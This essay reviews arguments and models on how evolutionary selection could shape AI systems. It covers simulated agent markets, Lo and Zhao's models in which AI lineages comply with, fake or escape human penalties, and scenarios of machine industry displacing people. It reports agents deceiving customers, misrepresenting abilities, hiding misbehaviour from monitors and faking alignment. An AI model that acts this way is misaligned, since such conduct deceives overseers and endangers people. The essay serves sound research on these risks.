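Evolution also produces cooperation. Vampire bats share blood with hungry companions, and most ants work for their colony without ever breeding. In *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, Vallstrom (2024) explains morality as a set of adaptations to problems of cooperation. He argues that AI systems capable of evolving would face the same pressure to cooperate as living things. Hendrycks argues that the mechanisms usually used to explain altruism are unlikely to make AI systems altruistic towards people, and may backfire. Both could be right if AI systems learn to cooperate mainly with one another.

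Kin selection explains why animals help their relatives. According to Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping spreads when rb > c, where c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number of extra offspring the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness, or how much more likely than average the recipient is to carry the same gene. Relatedness is one half for full siblings, so an animal that gives up one offspring to help a sibling spreads the gene only if the sibling gains more than two.

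Two identical copies of an AI system have a relatedness of one, so a disposition to help copies spreads whenever the copy gains more than the helper loses. Humans carry none of the system's code, so their relatedness to it is zero, and kin selection doesn't favour helping them however much they benefit. AI systems trained on human writing pick up human habits, but feeding a person doesn't produce more copies of the parameters behind those habits. Kin selection could therefore make AI systems generous to each other but not to people.

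Reciprocity can work between strangers. Helping someone benefits the helper if the value of the help returned, multiplied by the chance of getting it, is greater than the value of what the helper gives up. Suppose an AI-run industry spends 5 units a year supplying a town with power, and the town has a 90 per cent chance of returning work worth 8 units. The expected return is 7.2 units, so the industry gains by continuing. If machines can do the same work and the town's labour is worth only 1 unit, the industry gains by cutting the power.

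Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, expect something like the second case. They think consulting people would slow AI systems down, leaving the systems with no more reason to cooperate with us than we have to cooperate with gorillas. As economists might point out, people can trade even with someone who is better at everything, and both sides gain if each concentrates on what it does comparatively well. But those gains don't guarantee that a person's wages will cover the cost of food when machines are bidding for the farmland.

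Reputation can extend reciprocity, because onlookers may refuse to deal with a system that mistreats others. But onlookers may count only some kinds of mistreatment. A farmer who slaughters pigs can have a good reputation for paying debts, and AI systems might likewise trust a partner that kept its promises to other AI systems and ignored humans.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) that provides some evidence on whether AI agents learn to help one another. Agents based on large language models (LLMs) played a repeated game in which they could donate to one another. After each of ten generations, the most successful half survived and gave advice to newcomers. Cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not rise reliably with Gemini 1.5, and fell with GPT-4o. The same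 kind of selection could therefore make agents more or less cooperative, depending on the underlying model. The experiment did not include a group that received help but could never give any, which is the position people might find themselves in.

Group selection can favour altruists even when selfish individuals do better inside every group. For example, one group of 100 AI systems might include 90 altruists, and another group of the same size only 10. The first group works well and grows to 150, including 132 altruists. The second grows to only 110, including 9. The altruists' share falls within each group, but across both groups it rises from 50 to 54 per cent.

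Altruism can survive selection only if altruists can find one another and keep most selfish systems out of their groups. Otherwise selfish systems gradually take over inside every group. Hendrycks cites the biologist John Maynard Smith's point that a population of only altruists isn't evolutionarily stable, because anyone who exploits their generosity will do better than they do.

The altruists in a successful group also don't have to care about people. Group selection might protect human members if they help their group compete, but Hendrycks expects that groups made up only of AI systems will eventually have the advantage. He compares a mixed group to a jury of adults and toddlers. Close cooperation among AI systems can also hurt outsiders. In an experiment by Tian (2026), also described by Pilgrim and colleagues, an LLM wrote strategic advice for two trading agents, which used it to coordinate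 their prices. In a real market, this cooperation would have made their customers pay more.

An intelligent system might still conclude through moral reasoning that human suffering matters, even if people have nothing to offer in return. Humans have extended concern to distant strangers and to animals that will never repay them, so intelligent beings evidently can do this. AI systems could reach the same conclusion under selection, but selection would affect how many kept acting on it. If rivals that ignored people left 10 per cent more copies each generation, the moral systems would fall from 99 per cent of the population to half in about 48 generations. If acting on moral conclusions barely reduced the number of copies a system left, the moral systems could last for a very long time.

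Moral reasoning might also lead AI systems to conclusions people wouldn't like. Hendrycks quotes the AI scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber as saying that humans will not remain the crown of creation and that this is okay. He also cites the physicist Max Tegmark's account of a debate in which Google's co-founder Larry Page defended digital life as a desirable next step in cosmic evolution. If some intelligent humans can reason their way to accepting that machines may replace us, AI systems could presumably do the same.

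Vallstrom also thinks additional material resources bring diminishing benefits, so advanced societies may have no incentive to keep expanding into space. An AI system with enough energy for its purposes might likewise stop taking land. But a few systems that always sought more would still leave more successors than the others, unless the majority restrained them.

### Selection for usefulness

People still choose which AI systems to copy. In Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry argues that current selection pressures mostly favour the opposite of selfishness, because customers want accurate, friendly systems. A company whose chatbot encourages suicide or urges people to leave their spouses will rush to correct it.

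In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich find it plausible that aliens would share human vices such as selfishness and a hunger for power, because aliens would presumably have evolved by natural selection too. Optimists about AI reply that machines needn't share these vices, since machines are designed by engineers and don't have to fight for survival.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, extends a similar idea into a theory of where drives come from. A living body constantly breaks down and has to rebuild itself, so natural selection has given organisms inner guides that steer them away from danger before it kills them. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. Language models have never had to keep themselves alive, and they produce text for other people's purposes, taking their goals from the user's request. Heylighen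 therefore thinks they have no inner motive to preserve themselves, dominate anyone or compete for resources, and he expects selection by users to make them submissive and even sycophantic.

Heylighen's theory explains why today's language models lack drives of their own, which is a good reason to doubt that a chatbot secretly wants to survive. It is much less reassuring about a company that tells an agent to make as much money as possible, because the agent can buy up farmland to carry out that instruction without having any such drives. The theory also doesn't rule out drives in AI systems with a different history. If drives come from a long history of having to maintain oneself, systems that had to earn their own electricity and server space for many generations might acquire them.

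Sycophancy itself could also be dangerous. Hendrycks points out that people who reward an AI system for being right are really rewarding it for saying what they believe is right. A system selected this way might assure a water authority that its reservoirs are fine because that is what the authority wants to hear. Hendrycks and Heylighen agree that selection by users can produce sycophantic systems, but they differ over how much harm this might do.

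Evolved systems could be dangerous without being selfish in any ordinary sense, for example through flattery. Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao's 2026 article in *Philosophy of Science* is titled *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*. Pilgrim and colleagues still count them among those who warn that AI systems may evolve in uncontrolled ways. If selfishness isn't the source of the danger, proving that AI systems are docile wouldn't be enough to show that they are safe.

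### Experiments with competing AI agents

Pilgrim and colleagues tested how selection affects AI agents that have no information about it. They simulated a market of 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same arithmetic problem, which required multiplying two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtracting one product from the other.

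Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. The researchers then added one of two rules:

- In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500 units and the length of the answer didn't matter.
- In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but an agent paid 1 unit for every token it wrote. Tokens are the short chunks of text that language models produce.

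An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the market. To replace it, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors and had Claude write a variation of that agent's prompt, without telling Claude which market it was for. The agents could not have been scheming to survive, because they had no memory, received no feedback, and were not told about the payment rule or the possibility of bankruptcy.

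The rules made the starting population unprofitable in both markets. In the accuracy market, an agent had to be right at least 80 per cent of the time to avoid losing money, but at first the agents were right only 37 per cent of the time. In the token market, they wrote 309 tokens on average to earn 100 units. At that rate, an agent would go bankrupt in the fifth round.

| Average over ten runs | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
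|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Token market | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The prompts show how the populations changed. Surviving agents in the accuracy market were instructed to work step by step and double-check their calculations. In the token market, one late prompt included the line "Silence is mandatory". Selection there was severe, and in eight of the ten runs every surviving agent descended from a single founder.

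The third row of the table comes from a control in which the researchers removed two agents at random each round and copied others at random. Accuracy rose there too, though not by a statistically significant amount, perhaps because Claude tends to write more careful prompts when asked for a variation. The comparison supports selection as the cause of three of the four changes in the markets. The exception is the longer answers in the accuracy market, which did not differ significantly from those in the control.

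The collapse in the token market is the most important result for the debate about values, because that market rewarded short answers, not wrong ones. Short answers are usually less accurate in this model, and the correlation between accuracy and number of tokens was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents. Biologists call such characteristics correlated traits, since selection on one also changes the other. A market that rewarded fast construction could similarly produce AI systems that neglected safety without anyone wanting that.

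Pilgrim and colleagues think the resulting agents, cheap to run but useless to customers, resemble what Hendrycks calls selfish. The resemblance is limited, because the agents couldn't steal from anyone or take resources that someone else needed. A real customer would also soon stop paying for arithmetic that was wrong nine times out of ten. The researchers acknowledge that poor work would be less likely to succeed where customers check it, but they note that in some fields nobody checks. They used only one model and one kind of task, and adjusted some settings after a pilot run. The experiment shows that selection can happen under these conditions, but not how often it happens in real markets.

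Other experiments gave agents more opportunity to mislead people. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. In the sales setting, a 6.3 per cent increase in sales came with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. Ying and colleagues (2026) had agents bid for contracts and then rewrite their own instructions. Pilgrim and colleagues report that the agents came to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so.

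*Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) examined agents that adapt to experience after training ends. It tested two fairly small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When rule-breaking repeatedly brought higher rewards, models that initially behaved well drifted towards it, and successful violations spread from one agent to others.

These three studies support Hendrycks's prediction that competition can reward deception. In all of them, though, the researchers built a setting that rewarded deception or rule-breaking, so the results don't show how often such behaviour is rewarded elsewhere. The researchers also mostly studied learning by individual systems, which differs from selection among lineages because a model can adjust to rewards within hours without leaving any descendants.

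### Kind values and ruthless behaviour

Every agent in the simulated market ran on the same underlying model. Selection changed the agents' behaviour by changing their instructions, not the model's own dispositions. This illustrates a general difficulty with predicting which values selection will favour, because competitors, customers and inspectors can respond only to what a system does, not to what it ultimately wants.

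Suppose one AI system values expansion for its own sake, while another wants people to live long and happy lives. The second might reason that it can help far more people after it has grown. It would then build mines and power stations as fast as its rival and put off helping people until later. If the two systems behaved identically, they would leave the same number of copies, and selection couldn't favour either set of values.

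Carl Shulman made an early version of this argument in a 2012 blog post, *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading*. He thought that a civilisation with good aims could colonise space nearly as quickly as one that cared only about expanding. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered the assumption that people with loyal AI systems could copy any strategy used by rival AI systems with other goals, and so keep roughly their initial share of influence.

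If kind systems owned 90 per cent of all machine industry and every owner's holdings doubled each year, they would still own 90 per cent after ten years, when the whole industry would be about a thousand times larger. One per cent of their holdings would then be worth more than nine times the entire industry at the start, so waiting ten years would have made them much better able to help.

By this argument, natural selection tends to eliminate impatient kindness, but not necessarily kind values in general. If a generous system gives away one-eleventh of its output every generation while its rivals reinvest everything, the rivals grow 10 per cent faster, the same advantage that took a rare variant from 1 per cent to half in 48 generations. Patience is therefore adaptive in itself, and it can serve almost any ultimate goal.

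The same reasoning undermines some of Boudry's reassurance about human selection. A ruthless system could behave kindly until people stopped testing it, and customers who reward friendly behaviour wouldn't remove its selfishness, wherever that came from.

Christiano treated strategy-stealing as an assumption that could fail, and Joe Carlsmith returned to the problem in a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?* The assumption could fail if good values rule out some winning strategies. A ruthless system could threaten to poison a rival's water supply, or use a fast manufacturing process that makes the air unbreathable. A system that cares about people can't copy these methods without destroying what it wants to protect. Even if it could build the same weapons, its rivals could coerce it by threatening the people it cares about.

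Kind values might also fade during a long wait. If a system never acts on its kindness, selection does nothing to preserve it, just as selection stopped preserving eyesight in fish that live in dark caves. If each redesign had a one in a thousand chance of losing the original values, about 37 per cent of lineages would still have them after a thousand redesigns. Systems could check their successors and reject any whose values had changed, but a rival that skipped the checks could use that time to grow.

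A system that plans to be generous after the competition also has to wait until the competition ends, or at least slows enough that generosity no longer gives rivals an advantage. If new challengers kept appearing, the system might never reach the point where it could stop reinvesting, and no one would benefit from its good intentions.

Settling other galaxies can wait a million years, but people alive during the competition would die within days without water. A kind system that copied its rivals exactly would also take the farmland and the rivers, and people would die just as they would under a ruthless one. To keep them alive, it would have to keep supplying food, water and clean air throughout the competition, and could postpone only its other acts of generosity. Whether kind systems could keep up while doing this depends on what share of the machines' total output these necessities would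 require.

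## Models of humans and AI systems sharing resources

Hendrycks made his case mostly in words. In April 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen criticized this in a Marginal Revolution blog post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*. Hendrycks had put the probability of doom above 80 per cent, and Cowen asked why he had reached such extreme conclusions without a formal model, when evolutionary biology and economics have so many.

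Cowen wanted any model to include two things. One was that people will, at least for a while, copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, and few of us want to hire ruthless assistants. The other was principal-agent contracts, which economists use to study how an employer can get good work from someone whose effort is hard to observe. The usual answer is to pay by results. An agent that doesn't mind risk can take on all the gains and losses from its work, so it has a strong incentive to work well. An agent that dislikes risk needs some guaranteed pay, so it works a little less hard. If AI systems did nothing useful, people would stop investing in them.

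Both ideas are about the people who choose and pay for an AI system. A model of extinction must also include people outside that group and the resources they share with AI systems.

### Displacement without attack

A simple model in ecology describes two populations that live on the same resource. Each population grows when the resource is plentiful and shrinks when it is scarce, so each has a resource level at which its size holds steady. If a population's growth rate is aR − d, where R is the amount of resource available, a is how well the population turns it into growth and d is the death rate, that level is R* = d/a. The population with the lower R* eventually displaces the other, which is called competitive exclusion.

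Suppose that farms and machine sites compete for land, and that land becomes free when a farm closes or a machine site wears out. For every 1 per cent of land that is free, both farms and machine sites expand by 1 per cent a year. Each year 5 per cent of farms close and 2 per cent of machine sites wear out. If there are only farms, the share of free land settles at 5 per cent. The first machine sites then expand by 5 per cent a year and lose 2 per cent, so they keep growing until only 2 per cent of the land is free. At that point farms expand by 2 per cent a year and lose 5 per cent, so their number halves about every 23 years, even though no machine has attacked a farm or evicted a farmer.

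Two populations can coexist if two different resources limit them and each needs less of one resource than the other population does. Machine sites might do better in deserts, and farms in wet valleys. More generally, coexistence requires each population to limit its own growth more than the other's, so that whichever becomes rare can recover. A population can also survive because its competitor needs it.

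Experiments with plankton mostly fit the rule, but ecologists have tested it much less on larger organisms, because a single resource rarely limits them. Food and solar power both take land and sunlight, so people and machines can need the same resources even though people can live without electricity and machines don't eat. The outcome may depend on who can make do with worse land. Unlike plankton, farmers can also own their land and refuse to sell it.

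### How helping people can pay

Lo and Zhao model a situation in which AI systems still need people. In their model, people influence which systems multiply and can reward the ones that help, so it includes something like both of Cowen's ideas.

The basic unit is an AI instance, a fixed amount of computing power that can run one copy of a reference model. One generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which takes months to a year. In each generation, an instance is either aligned, spending part of its resources on a service to people such as public health or maintaining infrastructure, or self-directed, spending everything on making more copies. Lineages differ in f, the heritable share of their instances that are aligned.

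So far, nothing favours AI systems that help people. A service that makes people richer may be good for AI systems in general, but the lineage that provides it bears the burden while its rivals also benefit. Lo and Zhao find that shared failures may give helping an advantage. Instances of one lineage run on the same parameters and infrastructure, so one fault, power shortage or coordinated shutdown can stop all of them. If people then restore mainly the instances that helped them, helping insures a lineage against such failures.

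Insurance is valuable here because growth multiplies from one generation to the next. A lineage that triples four times and then leaves nothing has no descendants, however good its average was. Long-run growth therefore depends on the expected logarithm of the number of copies:

G(f) = (1 − p) log(copies in normal times) + p log(copies after a failure)

Here p is the probability of a failure in any one generation. The numbers in the following example are invented.

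| Copies left per instance | Normal times (probability 0.8) | Failure (probability 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 2 | 1 |
| Self-directed | 3 | 0 |

A lineage with aligned share f leaves 3 − f copies per instance in normal times and f copies after a failure, so G(f) = 0.8 log(3 − f) + 0.2 log f. G(f) is greatest when 0.2/f = 0.8/(3 − f), which gives f = 0.6.

A completely self-directed lineage has the highest average, 2.4 copies per generation compared with 2.04 for the mixed lineage, but the first failure wipes it out. A completely aligned lineage survives every failure, but in the long run it grows by a factor of about 1.74 per generation, compared with 1.82 for the mixed lineage. After a hundred generations, the mixed lineage is typically about 80 times as large as the aligned one.

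If people are careless and restore self-directed instances half the time, these instances leave half a copy on average after a failure, and the same calculation gives f = −0.2. A share can't be negative, so the best f is 0. The best f first reaches 0 when people restore self-directed instances three times in seven, or about 43 per cent of the time. Above that rate, helping is never worthwhile.

### Accuracy and self-repair

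When people can respond only by restoring instances after failures, Lo and Zhao's general formula for the aligned share that selection favours is:

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1)

An aligned instance gives up a fraction c of its normal copies by helping. People restore an aligned instance with probability s, the accuracy of restoration, and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. The copies an instance leaves after a failure come partly from human restoration, h_H, and partly from the lineage's own repairs, h_A. If the formula gives a number below 0 or above 1, the share is 0 or 1, respectively.

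The first term is the value of the insurance. The second subtracts the help that goes to instances that did nothing to earn it, and the third subtracts the repairs the lineage can make itself. In the invented example, c is one-third, and with perfect accuracy and no self-repair the formula again gives 0.6.

Lo and Zhao also use less generous numbers, with failures in 2 per cent of generations and a helping cost of 10 per cent. Selection then favours an aligned share of only 20 per cent, even if people never make a mistake and AI systems can't repair themselves. For selection to favour any helping, people have to be right about 86 per cent of the time. Once a lineage's own repair capacity reaches about a fifth of what people can offer, selection doesn't favour helping however accurate people are. The incentive to help also weakens as AI systems become more reliable, because insurance against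 rare failures is worth less.

Rewards in normal times can be much more powerful. Suppose people give the instances they favour a bonus worth a fraction B of their normal copies. If (2s − 1)B is at least c, where s is accuracy and c is the cost of helping, selection favours full alignment even when failures are very rare. With 90 per cent accuracy and a helping cost of 10 per cent, a bonus of 12.5 per cent is enough. Lo and Zhao compare this condition to Hamilton's rule, with accuracy taking the place of relatedness. The bonus is the part of their model closest to Cowen's contracts, but it works only while people can offer something that AI systems can't get more cheaply elsewhere.

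### Outgrowing the need for people

A lineage can stop depending on people by investing in its own recovery, for example in backup data centres and repair robots. This is another kind of insurance, and selection favours whichever kind gives more protection for the same cost. If each unit of resources invested in self-repair yields ζ units of restoration, the lineage does better without people once

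ζ > (2s − 1)h_H / c

The optimal aligned share drops abruptly to zero as soon as self-repair becomes the better use of resources, and the lineage continues to protect itself against losses without helping anyone. More accurate and more generous human help raises the threshold for this switch, but repair technology can still improve enough to cross it.

AI systems can also become less dependent on people without any new technology. If people can do only a fixed amount of restoration, a growing AI population has to share it. Suppose that each instance in the invented example can recover a quarter of a copy by itself, so that after a failure aligned instances leave 1.25 copies and self-directed ones leave 0.25. The best aligned share is then 0.4. If the AI population triples, each instance can expect only a third as much human help, and the best aligned share falls to zero.

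Helping then disappears for good if AI systems can keep growing alone. Lo and Zhao's condition for this is that (1 − p) log m + p log h_A is greater than zero, where m is the number of copies a self-directed instance leaves in normal times. In the example, the sum is 0.8 log 3 + 0.2 log 0.25, or about 0.60, so the AI population grows without limit and helping never returns. If the sum were negative, failures would keep the population from growing without limit, and a run of them might make helping advantageous again.

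### Free riders

Accurate restoration takes work, because somebody has to find out which AI systems helped. Lo and Zhao imagine two types of people, those who check and those who restore AI systems at random. If helpful AI benefits everyone equally, those who don't check get the same benefit without doing the work, so they have more descendants. Checking dies out, and then AI systems stop helping.

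Checking can survive if checkers keep part of the benefit, but only if enough people already check. A few checkers barely change average accuracy, so AI systems don't become more helpful and the checkers gain nothing. With the failure rate and costs of the invented example and no self-repair, more than 40 per cent of people would have to check perfectly if the rest restored at random.

The model treats careful checking as an inherited trait, which is a stretch because people can change their habits within a year and a government can tax everyone to pay for inspectors. But free riding can arise without inheritance, since a company or country that skips the checks saves money immediately. The problem could therefore develop much faster than in the model, where it takes generations of 25 to 30 years each. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that real human responses depend on institutions and collective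 decisions that they leave out.

### Enough help to survive

Even if selection favours some helping, it may not favour enough. Lo and Zhao write the growth rate of the human population as:

γ + Λ[fβ₊ − (1 − f)β₋]

Without AI, the human population would grow at rate γ. Aligned AI activity adds β₊ to that rate and self-directed activity subtracts β₋, with both effects scaled by Λ, people's exposure to AI activity. This exposure rises with the number of AI instances per person. If AI systems can outgrow people without human help and exposure can rise without limit, people survive if f, the aligned share of AI activity, is greater than β₋/(β₊ + β₋) and die out if it is smaller.

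In the invented example with some self-repair, the best aligned share was 0.4. If self-directed activity does as much harm as aligned activity does good, people need an aligned share above 0.5 to survive. The human population would then shrink towards zero even though two-fifths of AI instances continued to provide services to people.

The outcome is different if AI systems can't repair themselves and human help shrinks with the human population. As people die, failures hit AI systems harder, so the AI population falls and does less harm. Lo and Zhao show that under these conditions AI can't drive the human population to zero. But their model allows the population to recover from any fraction of its original size, however small. In reality, a few hundred survivors scattered across a continent might not recover, especially if the next AI failure came too late to help them.

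Between these cases, the result can depend on luck. Lo and Zhao simulated a world in which AI systems could partly repair themselves and received more human help as the human population grew, which made helping humans more worthwhile. They ran it 1,000 times from the same starting point, changing only the timing of failures. Within ten human generations, AI became helpful enough for lasting human growth in 52 per cent of the runs. In one of these runs, AI systems suffered five failures during the first human generation, while in a run that ended badly they suffered only one. The extra failures held the AI population back long enough for the human population to grow.

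### Penalties and evasion

People can currently refuse to deploy AI systems that behave badly, rather than waiting for failures. In Lo and Zhao's model of this kind of control, if people judge an instance to be self-directed, a penalty removes a fraction of the copies it would have left. People sometimes penalize instances that aren't self-directed and miss ones that are. An AI type can obey, accept the penalty, or use resources either to look aligned or to copy itself outside the channels people control.

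In their numerical case, real compliance reduces an instance's copies by 10 per cent, faking it by 15 per cent and escaping by 20 per cent. The judges are wrong 10 per cent of the time. The table shows how many copies each type leaves, relative to a self-directed instance that nobody penalises.

| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Faking | Escaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
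| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

Compliance wins only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. If the penalty is lower, bad behaviour is still worthwhile. If it is higher, faking wins, because the judges sometimes penalise compliant instances by mistake but never penalise successful fakers. Halving the judges' error rate to 5 per cent would remove the upper limit, so better evaluation can make compliance win where a harsher penalty can't. But if faking were less of a handicap than complying, no penalty would make compliance win.

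Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment that fits this pattern. Researchers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning, and under strong pressure the models kept misbehaving but hid it. The experiment trained individual models rather than making lineages compete, but the incentive was similar.

People's power to punish AI systems may also weaken, because they can cut off the systems only if they can manage without them. Lo and Zhao find that the share of people who benefit from staying independent equals the chance of a serious AI failure in a human generation divided by the fraction of offspring a person loses by staying independent. If such failures occur in 3 per cent of generations and independence reduces a person's offspring by 30 per cent, the share is 10 per cent. More reliable AI again makes things worse, because fewer people keep the skills and equipment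 to do without it.

Once control ends, the behaviour it established lasts only if other incentives support it, and any decline may be hard to see at first. Lo and Zhao simulated three cases with 50 AI generations to each human one. In all three, the aligned share averaged at least 87 per cent over the first human generation after control ended, but in one it was falling towards 20 per cent, well below the one-third that people needed to survive. Officials reviewing the first 25 years of AI behaviour might see little wrong.

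### How much depends on the assumptions

The thresholds for accuracy and self-repair come from the model of AI reproduction and don't depend on the equation for human growth, but they do depend on the instances of a lineage acting independently, so that one lineage can be partly aligned and partly self-directed. If all its instances do the same thing in each generation, mixing the two behaviours no longer protects the lineage, and selection favours either full alignment or none. In the invented example with self-repair, this change takes the best aligned share from 40 per cent to zero, though zero is best by only a very small margin.

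The results about human survival depend much more on assumed functional forms. Lo and Zhao assume that self-directed AI harms people and that the harm grows as AI becomes more abundant, rather than deriving the human growth equation from food, land or energy. If AI did no harm in their model, people would survive however selfish it became. They could also survive if exposure to AI had a low enough ceiling, because their own growth would then outweigh the harm. The model can therefore show when selection would stop favoring AI that helps people, but it doesn't explain why people would die without that help. Competitive exclusion is one possible reason, but that model leaves out AI's dependence on people, and nobody has yet put realistic figures for land and energy into either model.

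Lo and Zhao tested how often selection favours enough helping by drawing 400,000 combinations of values. At first, people in the model could not reward AI systems in normal times, and AI systems could not repair themselves. The aligned share was high enough in 2.4 per cent of combinations. This rose to 99.7 per cent when they made failures more frequent, helping less burdensome, human judgement more accurate and the required share lower. Adding a reward equal to 20 per cent of normal copies to the original ranges gave 36.4 per cent. They chose the ranges for illustration, so none of these figures is a probability of survival. No one has a record of the kind of shared failure that the model requires, so its most important number is close to a guess.

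Many of the results also assume that AI lineages always have the aligned share that is best for their own growth. In the three simulated cases, the median time to get near that share was 600 to 2,200 AI generations, or 12 to 45 human ones. A companion paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), suggests that this delay could shrink. If AI systems learn effectively, they adapt faster when they pass on what they have learned, and faster still when they also generate and test variants of themselves.

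### When AI systems design their successors

Harris's model of self-designing AI comes closer to meeting Cowen's first request. In it, people decide how much computing power to give each program's descendants. The model has no human population and no shared pool of land or energy, and people never lose control of the computers. So it can't show competition killing anyone, but it can show what people might get while they still decide how to allocate computing power.

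Programs that design their own successors might not become fitter. Each program in a line could design a slightly worse successor, and fitness could fall to zero. Harris proves that fitness approaches the highest value the programs can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which can only copy itself. The locked copies preserve past successes when new designs fail.

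Fit programs aren't necessarily good for people, though. If usefulness is bounded and varies smoothly with fitness, the programs' average usefulness settles at the level typical of the fittest ones. Even if this average is high, a tiny remaining fraction of bad programs could outweigh all the good ones if a single bad program can cause a catastrophe.

Harris also finds that if deceiving human evaluators adds to a program's fitness, evolution favours both real ability and deception. He suggests giving out computing power according to performance on well-defined tasks, without human judgement. This would remove the reward for flattering a judge, but the task would still have to measure the right thing. The token market that Pilgrim and colleagues simulated also involved no human judgement, yet it favoured agents that were bad at arithmetic. Lo and Zhao similarly find that when agents direct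 their own evolution and the evaluation has the wrong target, testing more variants only brings the agents to the wrong behaviour sooner, while their measured performance keeps improving.

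## How competition between AI systems could kill people who are not its target

Lo and Zhao assume in their model that self-directed AI shrinks the human population, but they don't specify what people would die of. Machine industry could starve people or make the planet too hot or polluted to live on, and wars between AI systems could also kill them.

### Losing farmland, water and power

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the computer scientist Critch and the mathematician Tsimerman, describes a scenario in which nobody plans to kill humanity. Companies hand their correspondence to language models and then buy humanoid robots. Many people come to see their robots as friends, and more and more countries grant robots legal rights. In 2030 unionised robots join the workforce as legal persons. They soon do almost all paid work and produce and buy most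 goods, leaving humans a minority of consumers and voters.

In one region after another, covering farmland with solar panels then becomes more profitable than farming it. Food runs short, and in some places pollution rises to levels that poison people but don't harm machines. Some people try to regain control by force, and the machines quickly kill them "as pests". Within a few years after the world abandons agriculture, most of the remaining humans have died of starvation or other side effects of the machine economy. The machines deliberately kill those who use force against them, so not every death here is collateral, though Critch and Tsimerman class the scenario as unintentional.

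They offer the story as a possibility to avoid, not a forecast, and its economics matter more than its dates. A solar farm produces about 10 watts per square metre of ground, averaged over day and night. At $30 per megawatt-hour, a hectare earns about $26,000 a year before costs, while a hectare of wheat at typical yields and prices earns less than $1,000. Solar farms haven't replaced farmland because people need only so much electricity and panels are expensive to build. Neither reason would hold for long if machines could always use more power and built the panels themselves.

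Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts. If that doubled three times and solar farms supplied all of it, they would cover about 16 million square kilometres, an area equal to the world's cropland. After six doublings they would cover most of the land on Earth. Machines could build first in deserts, which are sunnier and produce little food. The Sahara is more than half as large as all the world's cropland. But fields near ports, factories and power lines could be taken early, and the remaining cropland would be at risk once the deserts were full.

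Hungry people would bid up the price of food, which would slow the conversion of farmland to solar panels. For wheat to earn as much per hectare as panels, it would have to sell for about $7,500 a tonne. At that price, enough grain to keep one person alive for a year would cost about $1,700. The outcome depends heavily on who owns the machines, because people with shares in the machine industry could easily afford that much, but people whose only income came from work that a robot does for less could not.

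In Critch and Tsimerman's story, robots keep their own earnings and pledge to give them to charity, but the story doesn't explain why none of the money buys food for starving people. Selection could explain it, because robots that gave less away would have more to spend on new robots.

Farms can also fail while farmers still hold the land. Irrigation pumps and cold stores run on electricity, and making nitrogen fertiliser takes a great deal of energy, so harvests shrink if machines outbid farmers for power. Water is easier to share because machines, unlike crops, can use seawater for cooling or reuse the same fresh water. Under competition, though, an industry would do this only if fresh water cost more than the alternatives.

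### Heat

A machine industry powered by sunlight would eventually run out of land. One powered by nuclear fusion would need much less land but could overheat the planet, because nearly all the energy that people or machines use ends up as heat. Sunlight that falls on a solar panel would mostly have warmed the ground anyway, whereas fusion, fission and coal add heat that the Earth must radiate into space.

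Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, put human energy use at 633 exajoules a year, or about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and the sunlight Earth absorbs at about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts, after 30 per cent of what arrives is reflected. Human energy use is therefore about one six-thousandth of absorbed sunlight, so its direct warming effect is tiny. Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth*, gives a similar ratio and notes that the energy imbalance behind present climate change is about ten times as large as the waste heat from human energy use.

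The power a planet radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so its temperature after the extra heating is:

T = T₀ × (1 + H/S)^¼

Here H is waste heat, S is absorbed sunlight, and T₀ is 255 kelvin, the temperature at which the Earth radiates as much as it absorbs. Greenhouse gases keep the surface about 33 degrees warmer than that. Murphy treats those 33 degrees as fixed, so any rise in T warms the surface by the same amount.

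| Doublings of energy use | Multiple of present use | Waste heat as share of absorbed sunlight | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.017% | 0.01°C |
| 6 | 64 | 1.1% | 0.7°C |
| 9 | 512 | 8.5% | 5°C |
| 10 | 1,024 | 17% | 10°C |
| 11 | 2,048 | 34% | 19°C |
| 12 | 4,096 | 68% | 35°C |

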